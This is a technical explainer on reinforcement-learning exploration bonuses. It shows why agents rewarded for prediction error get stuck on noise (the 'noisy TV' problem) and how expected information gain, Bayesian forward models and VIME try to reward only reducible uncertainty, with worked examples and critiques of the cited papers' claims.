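# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in exploration bonuses

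## Why an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck on noise

In reinforcement learning, an exploration bonus (or intrinsic reward) is a reward that an agent computes for itself and adds to the task reward, so that it seeks out what it does not yet know. Many bonuses reward surprise by growing larger the worse the agent predicts what happens next. This works until the agent encounters something it can never learn to predict, such as static on a television screen. Its predictions of the static stay poor, so it keeps receiving the bonus for watching.

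Researchers usually attribute this problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and would disappear with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, would remain however much data of the same kind the agent collected. A bonus that rewarded only epistemic uncertainty should give the agent no incentive to watch the noisy television. Several families of methods try to compute such a bonus, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

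### Sparse rewards and visit counts

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the full state.

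Rewards are sparse when almost every step pays nothing. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a maze of nine rooms in which the agent earns 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room even a perfect route takes about 350 steps. An agent that moves at random will hardly ever get there, and until it has been there once it has no evidence that any action is better than any other. The exploration bonus fills the gap:

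total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β is a weight that the designer chooses.

The simplest bonus depends on visit counts instead of prediction. An agent that has been in a state n times receives a bonus of 1/n, or 1/√n, for going there again. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains the square root: confidence intervals around what the agent has learned about a state and action shrink as one over the square root of the number of tries. In small environments, bonuses of this size provably limit how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

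Counts are of little use when states rarely repeat. A camera image almost never recurs pixel for pixel, so nearly every count is zero and every image is as new as every other. Bellemare and colleagues repaired this with pseudo-counts. They fit a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far, and then check how much that probability rises once the model has seen the image one more time. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

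ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A tiny rise means that the model was already trained on many similar images, so the count is large. With this bonus, their agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. But the fix depends on the density model treating the right images as similar, which is hard with random imagery. Pathak and colleagues warn that counting methods, including their extensions to large state spaces, can fail in the same way as prediction-based methods.

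### Prediction error as a bonus

A forward model is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action. It suggests an obvious bonus. The agent predicts, acts, looks at what actually happened, and pays itself the squared difference:

bonus = (predicted next observation − actual next observation)²

summed over all the numbers that make up the observation. In practice the prediction usually concerns a compact set of features computed from the image, because models that predict raw pixels do badly.

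The bonus works at first because learned models predict best on inputs that resemble their training data, so error is high in places the agent has seldom visited. The agent goes there and collects training data for the predictions that were poor. As the error falls, the bonus disappears, and the policy shifts towards another place where the model still predicts badly. Schmidhuber (1991) described this loop in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and wrote that the controller gets "bored" with situations its model has learned to predict.

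An agent can make substantial progress with prediction error as its only reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents this way, with no task reward, in 54 simulated environments. With one choice of features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent in a large run discovered 11 levels. These results depend heavily on the fact that most of these games contain little randomness.

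### The noisy television

Schmidhuber described this failure in the same 1991 paper. He wrote that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will focus on the parts that are inherently unpredictable. The model keeps making wrong predictions there, so the controller keeps getting rewarded even though the model can't be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding the controller for improvements in the model rather than for the model's errors, an idea now called learning progress.

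Later papers repeated the point several times. *World Discovery Models* (2019) credits Oudeyer and co-workers in 2007 with the argument that white noise attracts agents that maximise prediction error. The television example seems to have appeared by 2010, since Pathak and colleagues take from Schmidhuber's paper of that year the example of an agent watching a screen of white noise, where every state is new and no pixel is predictable. Their own example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze.

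Later papers tend to cite Burda and colleagues for the name "noisy TV", although in 2018 they described it as "a common thought experiment". Their contribution was to implement it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Without a bonus, an agent never found the goal, while an agent with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

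*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) explains why a television still attracts the agent after it has seen every programme. Even if the agent has memorised all the channels, each press selects one at random, so its prediction of the next channel will usually be wrong. The paper concludes that the agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. In the maze experiment, however, some agents did learn to collect the reward consistently, given enough time. The task reward gave them a reason to leave the screen, which an agent driven by surprise alone would lack.

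Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is already there, like a television left on, from action-triggered noise, which the agent can switch on, as with a remote control. The distinction matters because a policy improves by comparing actions. If static covers a corner of the agent's view wherever it goes, it adds roughly the same amount to every action's bonus, so the comparison changes little. Leaves in a breeze are worse, since the agent can choose to stand and face them. With a remote control, one action reliably produces a high bonus, and an ordinary learning algorithm will find and repeat it.

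This kind of noise can come from a game's controls instead of a prop. *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, OpenAI's account of the same work, describes Atari experiments with "sticky actions", in which the controller sometimes repeats the agent's previous action in place of the current one. Researchers add this randomness to stop agents from memorising a deterministic game, but it also makes the passage from one room of *Montezuma's Revenge* to the next unpredictable.

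One well-known design, proposed by Pathak and colleagues, tries to avoid noise without estimating it. A network is trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next, and the forward model predicts only the features that this network learns. The network need not encode drifting leaves, because they don't help it predict the action. This fails when the agent has a remote control, because the picture on the screen then helps predict which button the agent pressed. Agents with these inverse-dynamics features were among those that the television slowed down in the maze.

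The other design is random network distillation, described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). One network learns to copy the output of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on the current observation, and the copying error is the bonus. OpenAI called the method immune to the noisy-TV problem, but *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) found that noisy televisions can also trap agents that use it.

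### What a squared error is made of

The trouble becomes more exact with a standard piece of statistics. Take one transition, and suppose that its outcome is a single number y whose true average, given the state and the action, is m. The forward model predicts p. Now imagine many copies of that model, each with its own random starting weights and its own sample of experience of the same size, and let q be the average of their predictions. Then

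average of (y − p)² = average of (y − m)² + (m − q)² + average of (p − q)²

or, in words,

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance.

To derive it, write the error y − p as (y − m) + (m − q) + (q − p) and square the sum. The cross terms average to zero, because the next outcome's deviation from m is independent of the model's past training and because q − p averages to zero by the definition of q. (The split also has a form in entropies, which suits models that predict whole probability distributions.)

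Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their average, and it would remain even if the model were perfect. Variance is the disagreement among the copies of the model, which make somewhat different predictions because each was trained on a different small sample of data. More data would bring their predictions closer together. Bias is the error that the copies share, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

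A useful exploration bonus would reward the variance, because that is the part of the error the model can reduce by learning from another visit. But the agent receives only the sum of the terms, so it can't tell which of them a squared error of 0.25 came from.

An agent faces three transitions, each with an outcome of 0 or 1. The first leads down a corridor that the agent has already walked 1,000 times, always with outcome 1. The second is a lever that it has never pulled and that always gives 1. The third is a television that shows picture 0 or picture 1 depending on the toss of a fair coin. For each transition, a simple forward model starts with a guess of 0.5, counts that guess as one observation, and predicts the average of the guess and all outcomes seen so far. The bonus, averaged over the possible coin tosses, is as follows.

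| Transition | Before any new visit | After 1 visit | After 10 visits | After 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Untried lever | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0021 | 0.0000002 |
| Fair-coin television | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.2707 | 0.2502 |

The lever and the television start with the same bonus, but the television's is five times as large after one visit to each and about a million times as large after 1,000. The coin's squared error levels off at 0.25 because a model that predicts exactly one half is off by one half on every toss. That 0.25 is noise. The excess above it (0.0625, then 0.0207, then 0.0002) is variance, the only part of the television's bonus that reflects anything left to learn. A visit-count bonus of 1/√n would fade equally for the lever and the television, which is the right behaviour here, but only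 because this television has two pictures and not an endless supply of static.

Strictly, the model's early error on the lever is bias rather than variance, since every copy of the model starts from the same guess of 0.5 and makes the same mistake. But data removes this bias, so a bonus should reward it just as it rewards variance. Bias causes trouble only when no amount of data would remove it.

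A fourth transition shows that prediction error can persist without chance. A lamp lights on every second press of a button, and a counter on the wall displays the number of presses. The simple forward model cannot use the counter and can only predict one fixed number for the lamp, so it settles near one half and is wrong by about one half every time. Its squared error stays at about 0.25, the same as the coin's. This is model misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true dynamics.

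In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: misspecification, too little data, randomness in the target, and an optimiser that fails to find the best model available. The optimiser's failures can add to the bias term if every copy of the model fails in the same way, or to the variance term if each fails differently, and more data may not remove that variance. In their maze study, Burda and colleagues say that a poor learning algorithm, an impoverished model class or a partial view of the state can produce exactly the same problem as true randomness. Schmidhuber had already raised a related problem alongside noise in 1991, which is that some parts of an environment follow a mapping too complex to learn easily.

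Savinov and Lillicrap report an apparent real case from a set of 3D mazes in which the agent carries a laser-like gadget. It can fire the gadget at the walls, but this doesn't help it find the goal. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept firing anyway. They write that the result of each shot should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. They inferred this from the agent's behaviour and did not test it, so a larger model or longer training might have ended the habit. They could not have determined whether either would from the prediction error alone.

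## Expected information gain, the part of uncertainty that data can remove

An agent with a single forward model can measure the model's error but has no record of how much it still has to learn. A Bayesian agent keeps such a record. It has a family of forward models, one for each setting of the parameters θ, and represents its beliefs by giving each setting a probability p(θ). For the two-picture television, θ could be the chance of picture 1. With no information about the television, the agent would spread its belief evenly over every value between 0 and 1.

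When the agent sees the next state s′, it updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

new p(θ) = old p(θ) × p(s′ | θ) / p(s′)

Here p(s′ | θ) is the probability that model θ gave to what actually happened. The average of those probabilities over the agent's beliefs is p(s′), the agent's own overall prediction. Models that predicted the outcome better than average gain weight, and the others lose it. The information gain of the observation is the KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones:

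information gain = average of log(new p(θ) / old p(θ)), taken over the new beliefs

Information gain is zero when an observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs. The agent chooses an action before it sees the next state s′, so it uses the expected information gain, which is the average gain over all possible next states, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. For a world whose rules don't change, *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) treats maximising information gain as the optimal way to learn and uses it as the standard for judging other bonuses.

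### Total, irreducible and reducible uncertainty

Bayes' rule can turn this average over beliefs into an average over predictions. Dividing both sides by the old p(θ) gives

new p(θ) / old p(θ) = p(s′ | θ) / p(s′)

so the logarithm inside the information gain equals log p(s′ | θ) − log p(s′). The entropy H of a random outcome is the average of −log of its probability. It is zero for a certain outcome and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a fair coin (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Averaging over both θ and s′ therefore gives

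I(θ; S′) = H(S′) − average over θ of H(S′ | θ)

The left side is the expected information gain, also called the mutual information between the parameters and the next state. All the terms are conditioned on a given state and action and on the data so far.

H(S′) is the total uncertainty about the next state, whatever its cause. To get the second term, the agent calculates how unpredictable the next state would still be if each candidate model were true, then averages the results. This average is the agent's current estimate of the irreducible uncertainty, and subtracting it from H(S′) leaves the reducible part. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes the reducible part as the expected surprise of the next state minus the irreducible part of that surprise.

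The bonus, H(S′) minus the average of H(S′ | θ), is large only when the candidate models make different predictions. If they all predict the same fair coin, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) shows that the bonus also equals the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the overall prediction. When the models are a handful of neural networks, this average measures how much they disagree.

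Caron and colleagues also write this quantity as the entropy of the agent's beliefs about θ before the observation minus the entropy after it, and they call the remaining entropy aleatoric. That label is misleading. After one flip of a coin with unknown bias, the agent is still very unsure of the bias, but more flips would remove that uncertainty. The split into reducible and irreducible parts applies to the entropy of the next state.

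### A coin-flipping television

Suppose an agent watching the television with two pictures starts with a uniform belief about θ, written Beta(1, 1). After it has seen h showings of picture 1 and t showings of picture 0, its belief is Beta(1 + h, 1 + t), which narrows around the observed frequency of picture 1 as the counts grow.

Before any flip, the agent's overall prediction is one half for each picture, so the total uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693. The irreducible part is the average of

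−θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

over all θ between 0 and 1. Each of the two terms integrates to 1/4, which makes 0.5. This is less than 0.693 because the agent's beliefs still include heavily biased televisions, whose pictures would be fairly easy to predict. The reducible part is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193.

The definition gives the same answer. If picture 1 appears, the belief changes from a flat density of 1 to a sloping density of 2θ. The KL divergence between them is the integral of 2θ ln(2θ), which is ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193. By symmetry, picture 0 gives the same gain.

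Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, use a general formula for beliefs of this kind. When both pictures have appeared equally often, it reduces to

reducible part = ln 2 − [1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(2a)]

where a is one more than the number of times each picture has appeared. After 50 of each, a is 51 and the sum in brackets is 0.688, which leaves 0.0049.

| Flips seen, half of each picture | Total | Irreducible | Reducible |
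|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

As the agent observes more flips, the reducible part of the uncertainty shrinks and the irreducible part grows by the same amount. The total, H(S′), stays constant, so an agent that received it as a bonus would have as much reason to watch after 1,000 flips as before the first.

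The same formula applies to the lever that always gives 1. After 100 pulls, the lever's expected information gain is 0.0041, close to the television's 0.0049 after 100 flips. By then, the simple forward model in the previous section would have a squared prediction error about 10,000 times as large for the television as for the lever.

The television's bonus never reaches zero, because the agent can always estimate θ a little more precisely. Sun and colleagues note that the total expected gain from T flips grows like the logarithm of T. The first 100 flips yield about 1.9 nats, and the next 9,900 add only about 2.3. An agent with anything else left to learn will soon gain more by exploring elsewhere.

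### The variance version

When outcomes are numbers, the law of total variance gives a similar split:

variance of S′ = average over θ of the variance of S′ given θ + variance over θ of the mean of S′ given θ

The first term on the right is irreducible and the second is reducible. For the unwatched television, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.167 irreducible and 0.083 reducible. After 50 viewings of each picture, it splits into 0.2476 and 0.0024.

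This formula looks like the earlier split of squared error into noise, squared bias and variance, but it has no bias term because it averages over the outcomes the agent expects rather than the true outcomes. If none of the agent's candidate models is right, neither the variance formula nor the entropy formula will reveal it.

The variance version also misses some of what the agent could learn, because it compares only the means of the predictions. Suppose the agent has two equally likely models of a gauge. One predicts a reading of exactly 0, and the other predicts +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both have a mean of 0, so the reducible variance is zero, and a bonus based on it would give the agent no reason to look at the gauge. Yet a single reading would show which model is right, so the expected information gain is 0.693 nats, which is all there is to learn.

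The law also holds for any collection of predictions, whether or not they represent beliefs. Furutanpey and Dustdar apply it to the outputs of several neural networks and say they do not claim that the result has a Bayesian meaning.

### How information gain relates to visit counts

Sun and colleagues prove a bound that connects this bonus to visit counts. Suppose that an action has K possible outcomes, and that the agent learns their probabilities separately for every state and action. Then

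expected information gain < (K − 1) / (2n)

where n is the number of visits plus the weight of the initial belief, which is 2 for the television. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, however improbable, so noise cannot keep the bonus up. For the television after 100 flips it gives 1/204, or 0.0049, which is almost exactly the true value.

In a small world, expected information gain behaves much like a count bonus that falls as 1/n. The 1/√n bonus from the previous section falls more slowly because it scales with the width of a confidence interval, while information gain scales with the square of that width.

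For images, the link runs through the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues. Furutanpey and Dustdar cite their result as a chain:

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1 / pseudo-count

Prediction gain is log ρ′ − log ρ, with ρ and ρ′ as in the pseudo-count formula. The chain of inequalities guarantees that little is left to learn when the pseudo-count is large, but little may be left to learn even when it is small. The information gain also concerns the density model and does not directly measure what is left to learn about the forward model. Caron and colleagues call a count bonus an explicit measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports.

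Furutanpey and Dustdar had meant to measure the reducible part of uncertainty in their own system by the variance between their networks, but the networks became so alike that this variance was only about 10⁻⁷. They use a count instead, and do not claim that it is an accurate substitute.

The bound is weak when K is large. Suppose that the television has a million equally likely pictures and that the agent starts with a uniform belief over every possible set of picture frequencies. By the formula of Sun and colleagues, the first press of the remote control has an expected information gain of 0.423 nats. After 1,000 presses, the expected gain from the next press is still 0.422 nats. The agent does not know the million frequencies and would learn more about them from more presses, so it is not mistaking noise for knowledge. An agent that was certain from the start that all the pictures are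 equally likely would gain nothing from any press.

The ideal bonus can keep an agent watching a television for a very long time if the agent's family of models treats every picture as a separate fact to learn. Sun and colleagues describe a related problem with an infinite row of slot machines, where machine k has k possible outcomes. The expected information gain from the first pull of a machine grows with k. They conclude that the agent's long-run goal makes sense only if the total information in the environment, or the rate at which it grows, is bounded.

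### When the bonus provably fades

A table of outcome frequencies is no use for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Caron and colleagues prove results for that case. They assume that the next state is

next state = f(state, action) + noise

where f is an unknown function and the noise has a normal distribution of the same, unknown size everywhere. The agent has a prior over both f and the size of the noise. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the information gain from a transition then goes to zero as the data grows.

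The proposition requires the true dynamics to lie in the support of the prior, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood around them, however small, with distance measured by KL divergence. Caron and colleagues call this assumption mild, but it fails under model misspecification, and then the proof does not apply. The proof also requires data that can distinguish the true dynamics from distant models.

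Under these conditions, Schwartz's 1965 theorem implies that the agent's beliefs concentrate around the truth. Once they have shrunk to a single point, another observation cannot change them, so the information gain is zero. Caron and colleagues write this last step as the entropy of a point belief minus itself. For continuous parameters that entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined and the step is closer to a sketch than a proof. The conclusion is still plausible, and for finite tables the bound of Sun and colleagues implies it directly.

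Caron and colleagues derive as a corollary that if the bonus fades, the value of each state under the combined reward converges to its value under the task reward alone.

Proposition 3.3 adds a speed. It requires f to be smooth and the prior to be a Gaussian process, a standard probability distribution over functions, of a suitable type. The bonus then shrinks at the rate

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α))

where n is the amount of data, d is the number of state and action variables that go into f, and α measures how smooth f is. With two inputs and α = 2 the rate is n^(−1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. With ten inputs it is n^(−1/7), and the same reduction takes 10 million times as much. In one of their own experiments, a simulated ant has 27 state features and 8 action variables, which is far beyond the range where this formula promises anything useful.

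The rate is best read as the slowest the bonus can fade. Even for an extremely smooth f, the rate only approaches n^(−1/2), while the coin's bonus falls as 1/n. The rate also applies to data that arrives passively or at random, although an exploring agent chooses its own data. Caron and colleagues cite cases in which choosing the data speeds up learning, but they do not prove that their agent benefits this way.

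Sun and colleagues study an agent that chooses its own data, but only in a finite world. They assume that random actions would eventually lead from any state to any other, and prove that an agent that always follows their approximate plan for gaining information will, with probability one, try every action in every state infinitely often. Together with the bound on the gain, this means that the bonus goes to zero everywhere, however noisy the transitions are.

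Neither proof covers continuous states with noise whose size varies across states. Caron and colleagues illustrate that case with a simple regression problem. They trained several neural networks, each of which predicts a full probability distribution, and compared predictive entropy, which corresponds to H(S′), with expected information gain. When the noise was the same everywhere, both measures were high where data was missing. When they made the middle region noisier, predictive entropy rose sharply there, but expected information gain stayed low because the networks had plenty of data from that region. This result is consistent with the identity, but it comes from one small example with an approximate form of the bonus.

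### From experimental design to knowledge-seeking agents

Expected information gain is older than reinforcement learning. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) credits Lindley, in 1956, with first using it to measure the information an experiment provides. A statistician who can run only one experiment can calculate the expected gain of each candidate and choose the one with the highest. An exploring agent must also account for how each experiment changes where it is, and therefore which experiments it can run next.

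Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber brought information gain into reinforcement learning in 1995. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), their method, reinforcement driven information acquisition, was meant for non-deterministic environments and used information gain as an intrinsic reward. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) explains why this answered Schmidhuber's 1991 problem. The gain is small both where the agent already predicts well and where there is nothing it could learn, so the agent has little incentive to explore either.

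Sun and colleagues prove that the expected information gain of a sequence of actions is the sum of the expected gains of its steps. Such an agent can therefore plan backwards from its last action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the resulting policy maximizes expected information gain under the agent's prior. But the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, looking ten steps ahead involves about 10¹⁶ combinations. In their approximation, the agent plans as though its beliefs will stay fixed, then updates them and plans again after every step. The resulting error shrinks with the square of the smallest visit count.

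Information gains are additive only in expectation, which matters for any agent that is rewarded for each gain after making an observation. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes and tracked a learner's beliefs. The sum of the single-step gains rose steadily, but the distance between the current beliefs and the original ones went up and down. Some observations moved the beliefs back towards where they started, and these moves still counted as gains. An agent's accumulated bonus can therefore be much larger than what it has learned overall. Later methods such as *VIME* (2016), which approximates the gain with a neural network, still add it up step by step as an intrinsic reward.

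In another line of work, Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed a theoretical agent whose only goal is to gather knowledge. It aims to explore its world completely and needs no teacher or task reward. Its candidate models include every deterministic world that a computer program could generate. Its reward is −log of the probability it gave to what it then observed, so it seeks out high entropy.

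In a deterministic world, where every candidate model predicts a single outcome, H(S′ | θ) is zero for all of them. The irreducible term is therefore zero, and total entropy equals expected information gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking goals coincide in deterministic environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments, meaning that in the long run each does as well by its own goal as the best possible policy.

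Once the world contains chance, the irreducible term is no longer zero, and the entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for it. Orseau acknowledged this in a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), saying that his agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The fix was to reward the KL divergence between old and new beliefs instead. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the candidate worlds to all computable stochastic environments. They report proofs that the new agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps it could never escape, which makes sense for an agent that plans for future information, since a trap would cut it off from the rest of the world.

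*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, put the two kinds of agent in a grid world where a tile next to the starting position produced uniformly random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly. The KL agent explored normally because watching the tile did not change its beliefs. Bayes' rule implies that beliefs stay exactly the same only if all the candidate worlds assign the same probabilities to the tile's observations. An agent that was unsure of those probabilities would have had something to learn from the tile and, like the agent with the two-picture television, a reason to watch it for a while before moving on.

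## Information gain from a Bayesian neural network

A table of outcome counts is impractical for a robot with a continuous state, even if the state is divided into bins. For one simulated walking robot, the state and motor commands total 26 numbers, so a table with ten bins for each would need 10²⁶ entries. *VIME* (variational information maximizing exploration), a 2016 method by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, replaces the table with a neural network and the exact update with an approximation.

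### A belief over every weight

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight, where an ordinary network stores a single number. In VIME, the belief about each weight i is an independent Gaussian with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Drawing a value for every weight gives one complete forward model, so the belief q(θ) amounts to an infinite collection of them.

The true posterior, which Bayes' rule would give, is intractable for such a network. VIME looks for the q closest to it by maximizing the variational lower bound:

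L(q) = average over q of log p(data | θ) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours weights that predict the recorded transitions, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. This works because

log p(data) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ true posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) must bring q closer to the true posterior.

When a new transition arrives, VIME treats the current belief q as the prior and looks for the updated belief q′ that minimizes

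KL(q′ ‖ q) − average over q′ of log p(s′ | s, a, θ)

The bonus is KL(q′ ‖ q), the divergence of the new belief from the old one. Houthooft and colleagues also tried the opposite direction and noticed no significant difference, since the two directions agree when the change in belief is small.

### The one-step shortcut

Solving that minimization for thousands of transitions would be slow, so VIME takes a single Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature. Close to the current belief, the KL term curves much more sharply than the likelihood term, so VIME uses only the curvature of the KL term. With independent weights this curvature is a diagonal matrix H, which is trivial to invert. The bonus becomes

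KL(q′ ‖ q) ≈ ½ λ² ∇ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇

where ∇ is the gradient of the minimized expression and λ is a step size, set to 0.01. Filling in the entries of H gives

bonus ≈ ½ λ² × sum over weights of σᵢ² (gᵢ² + hᵢ²/2)

where gᵢ and hᵢ measure how steeply the average log-likelihood of the new state changes with μᵢ and σᵢ.

For a Gaussian likelihood, gᵢ is roughly the prediction error times the prediction's sensitivity to weight i, divided by the assumed noise variance. The main part of the bonus is therefore the squared prediction error multiplied by the agent's remaining uncertainty about the weights behind the prediction. Because static keeps that error high, the bonus can fade only if the widths σᵢ shrink, so VIME's protection against noise depends on estimating those widths accurately.

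The full method repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the transitions in a pool that keeps the most recent 100,000.
2. Compute the bonus of each new transition with the one-step formula, holding the belief fixed.
3. Divide the bonus by a typical recent value, multiply it by a weight η, and add it to the task reward.
4. Train the belief on random samples from the pool.
5. Update the policy with any standard reinforcement-learning method.

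For step 5, the main experiments use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### Gain after the observation

VIME rewards the gain from the outcome that actually occurred, not the expected gain. A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose that each reading of a gauge equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that after 100 readings the agent's belief about θ has variance 1/100. The expected gain from the next reading is ½ ln(1 + 1/100), or 0.0050 nats. If the reading differs from the prediction by e, the actual gain is

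0.000025 + 0.0049 e²

A perfectly predicted reading therefore yields almost no gain, while one that is off by 3 yields a gain of 0.044, about nine times the expected gain. Both narrow the belief by the same amount, but the second also shifts its mean. Averaged over the readings the agent expects, the actual gain is again 0.0050.

A policy learner can average out this scatter over many transitions. *VIME* equates the resulting average, taken over the true dynamics, with the expected gain, but the two are strictly equal only if the agent's overall prediction matches those dynamics. If outcomes scatter more widely than the agent predicts, the actual gain is larger than the expected gain, and the agent gets too large a bonus for noise. Rewarding the actual gain can also be useful, because an agent that is confident and wrong gets a large bonus when an outcome contradicts its prediction, even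 though its expected gain was close to zero.

Because VIME measures the gain afterwards, the agent also has to come across something new before it can be rewarded for it. One reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that VIME learns a dynamics model but doesn't use it to find a policy (NIPS, 2016). Houthooft and colleagues list planning with the model as future work.

Because step 2 holds the belief fixed, the agent can also collect much more bonus from one batch than there is to learn from it. Most of the experiments collect 5,000 steps before each update. If the agent spent all of them reading the gauge, each reading would give a bonus of about 0.0050 nats, for a total of 25. Updating after every reading would give an expected total of only 2.0.

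### Dividing by the median

In step 3, VIME divides each bonus by an average of the median bonuses from earlier trajectories. Houthooft and colleagues argue that a relative bonus has the same effect as an absolute one, because the variance of the KL divergence goes to zero once the model has learned everything.

That is true before the division, but not necessarily after it. In the gauge example, the gain after n readings is about e²/(2n), and the division cancels the n. A reading that is off by 3 produces a gain about 20 times the median, whether it comes after 100 readings or a million. Caron and colleagues' proof that the bonus eventually stops distorting the values of states requires the bonus to fade, so it does not cover this scaled version.

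A second NIPS reviewer raised the same concern, writing that if the model has converged, the scaled bonus is at best 1 everywhere, which is harmless, and at worst a high-variance ratio of tiny numbers. (A constant bonus is harmless only if all episodes have the same length, because otherwise the agent can collect more of it by prolonging them.) The reviewer asked for evidence that the division was needed, and another reviewer asked whether learning became unstable without it. None of the published experiments omits the division.

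### The missing noise scale

The agent needs to know how much noise to expect before it can judge how much it can learn about the weights from a prediction error. If it assumes too little noise, it treats noise as evidence about the weights.

*VIME* doesn't give the noise scale of its forward model or state whether that scale is fixed or learned. The appendix lists the spread of the prior over weights and mentions a standard deviation for the policy's random actions, but neither is the forward model's noise scale. The README that OpenAI published with the code doesn't give it either. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how VIME would respond to a noisy television.

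### What the experiments tested

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks, with 10 random seeds per setting. In the three tasks with sparse rewards, the agent earned a reward of 1 when a car escaped from a valley, when a pole on a cart pointed upwards, or when a running robot had moved forward more than five units. VIME reached the goal in most cases. A baseline that used TRPO with Gaussian noise on the motor commands almost never did, and a second baseline that used the Bayesian network's squared prediction error as the bonus also did badly.

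VIME also made progress on *SwimmerGather*, where a two-link robot must learn to swim before it can collect apples and avoid bombs. With denser rewards, it improved on ordinary exploration in most combinations of task and learning algorithm. Adding random noise to the rewards did not help, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing them.

None of the task descriptions includes a source of noise that the agent could seek out, so the results show that VIME explores well but not that it ignores noise. Its advantage over the prediction-error bonus must have some other cause, which the paper does not isolate.

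In a smaller test of the bonus itself, described in the appendix, Houthooft and colleagues trained a network on a one-dimensional curve and then added data from outside the training range. The KL divergence rose sharply, then fell as the network learned the new data. An agent needs this response to novelty, but prediction error would rise and fall in the same way. Testing whether the bonus separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would also require data that stays unpredictable even after training.

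### Where the approximations can fail

Assuming that weights are independent can hide the uncertainty that an agent should explore. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1. One action measures their sum and another measures their difference, each with noise of variance 1. After trying the first action 100 times and the second never, the agent knows the sum well but has learned nothing about the difference.

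| | Expected gain, exact belief | Expected gain, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar action (sum) | 0.0050 | 0.0098 |
| Untried action (difference) | 0.549 | 0.0098 |

Under the exact belief, if one weight is higher, the other must be lower. The closest belief with independent weights can't represent this dependence, so it makes both weights look well known. The bonus for the untried action should be about 110 times the bonus for the familiar one, but the approximation makes the two bonuses equal.

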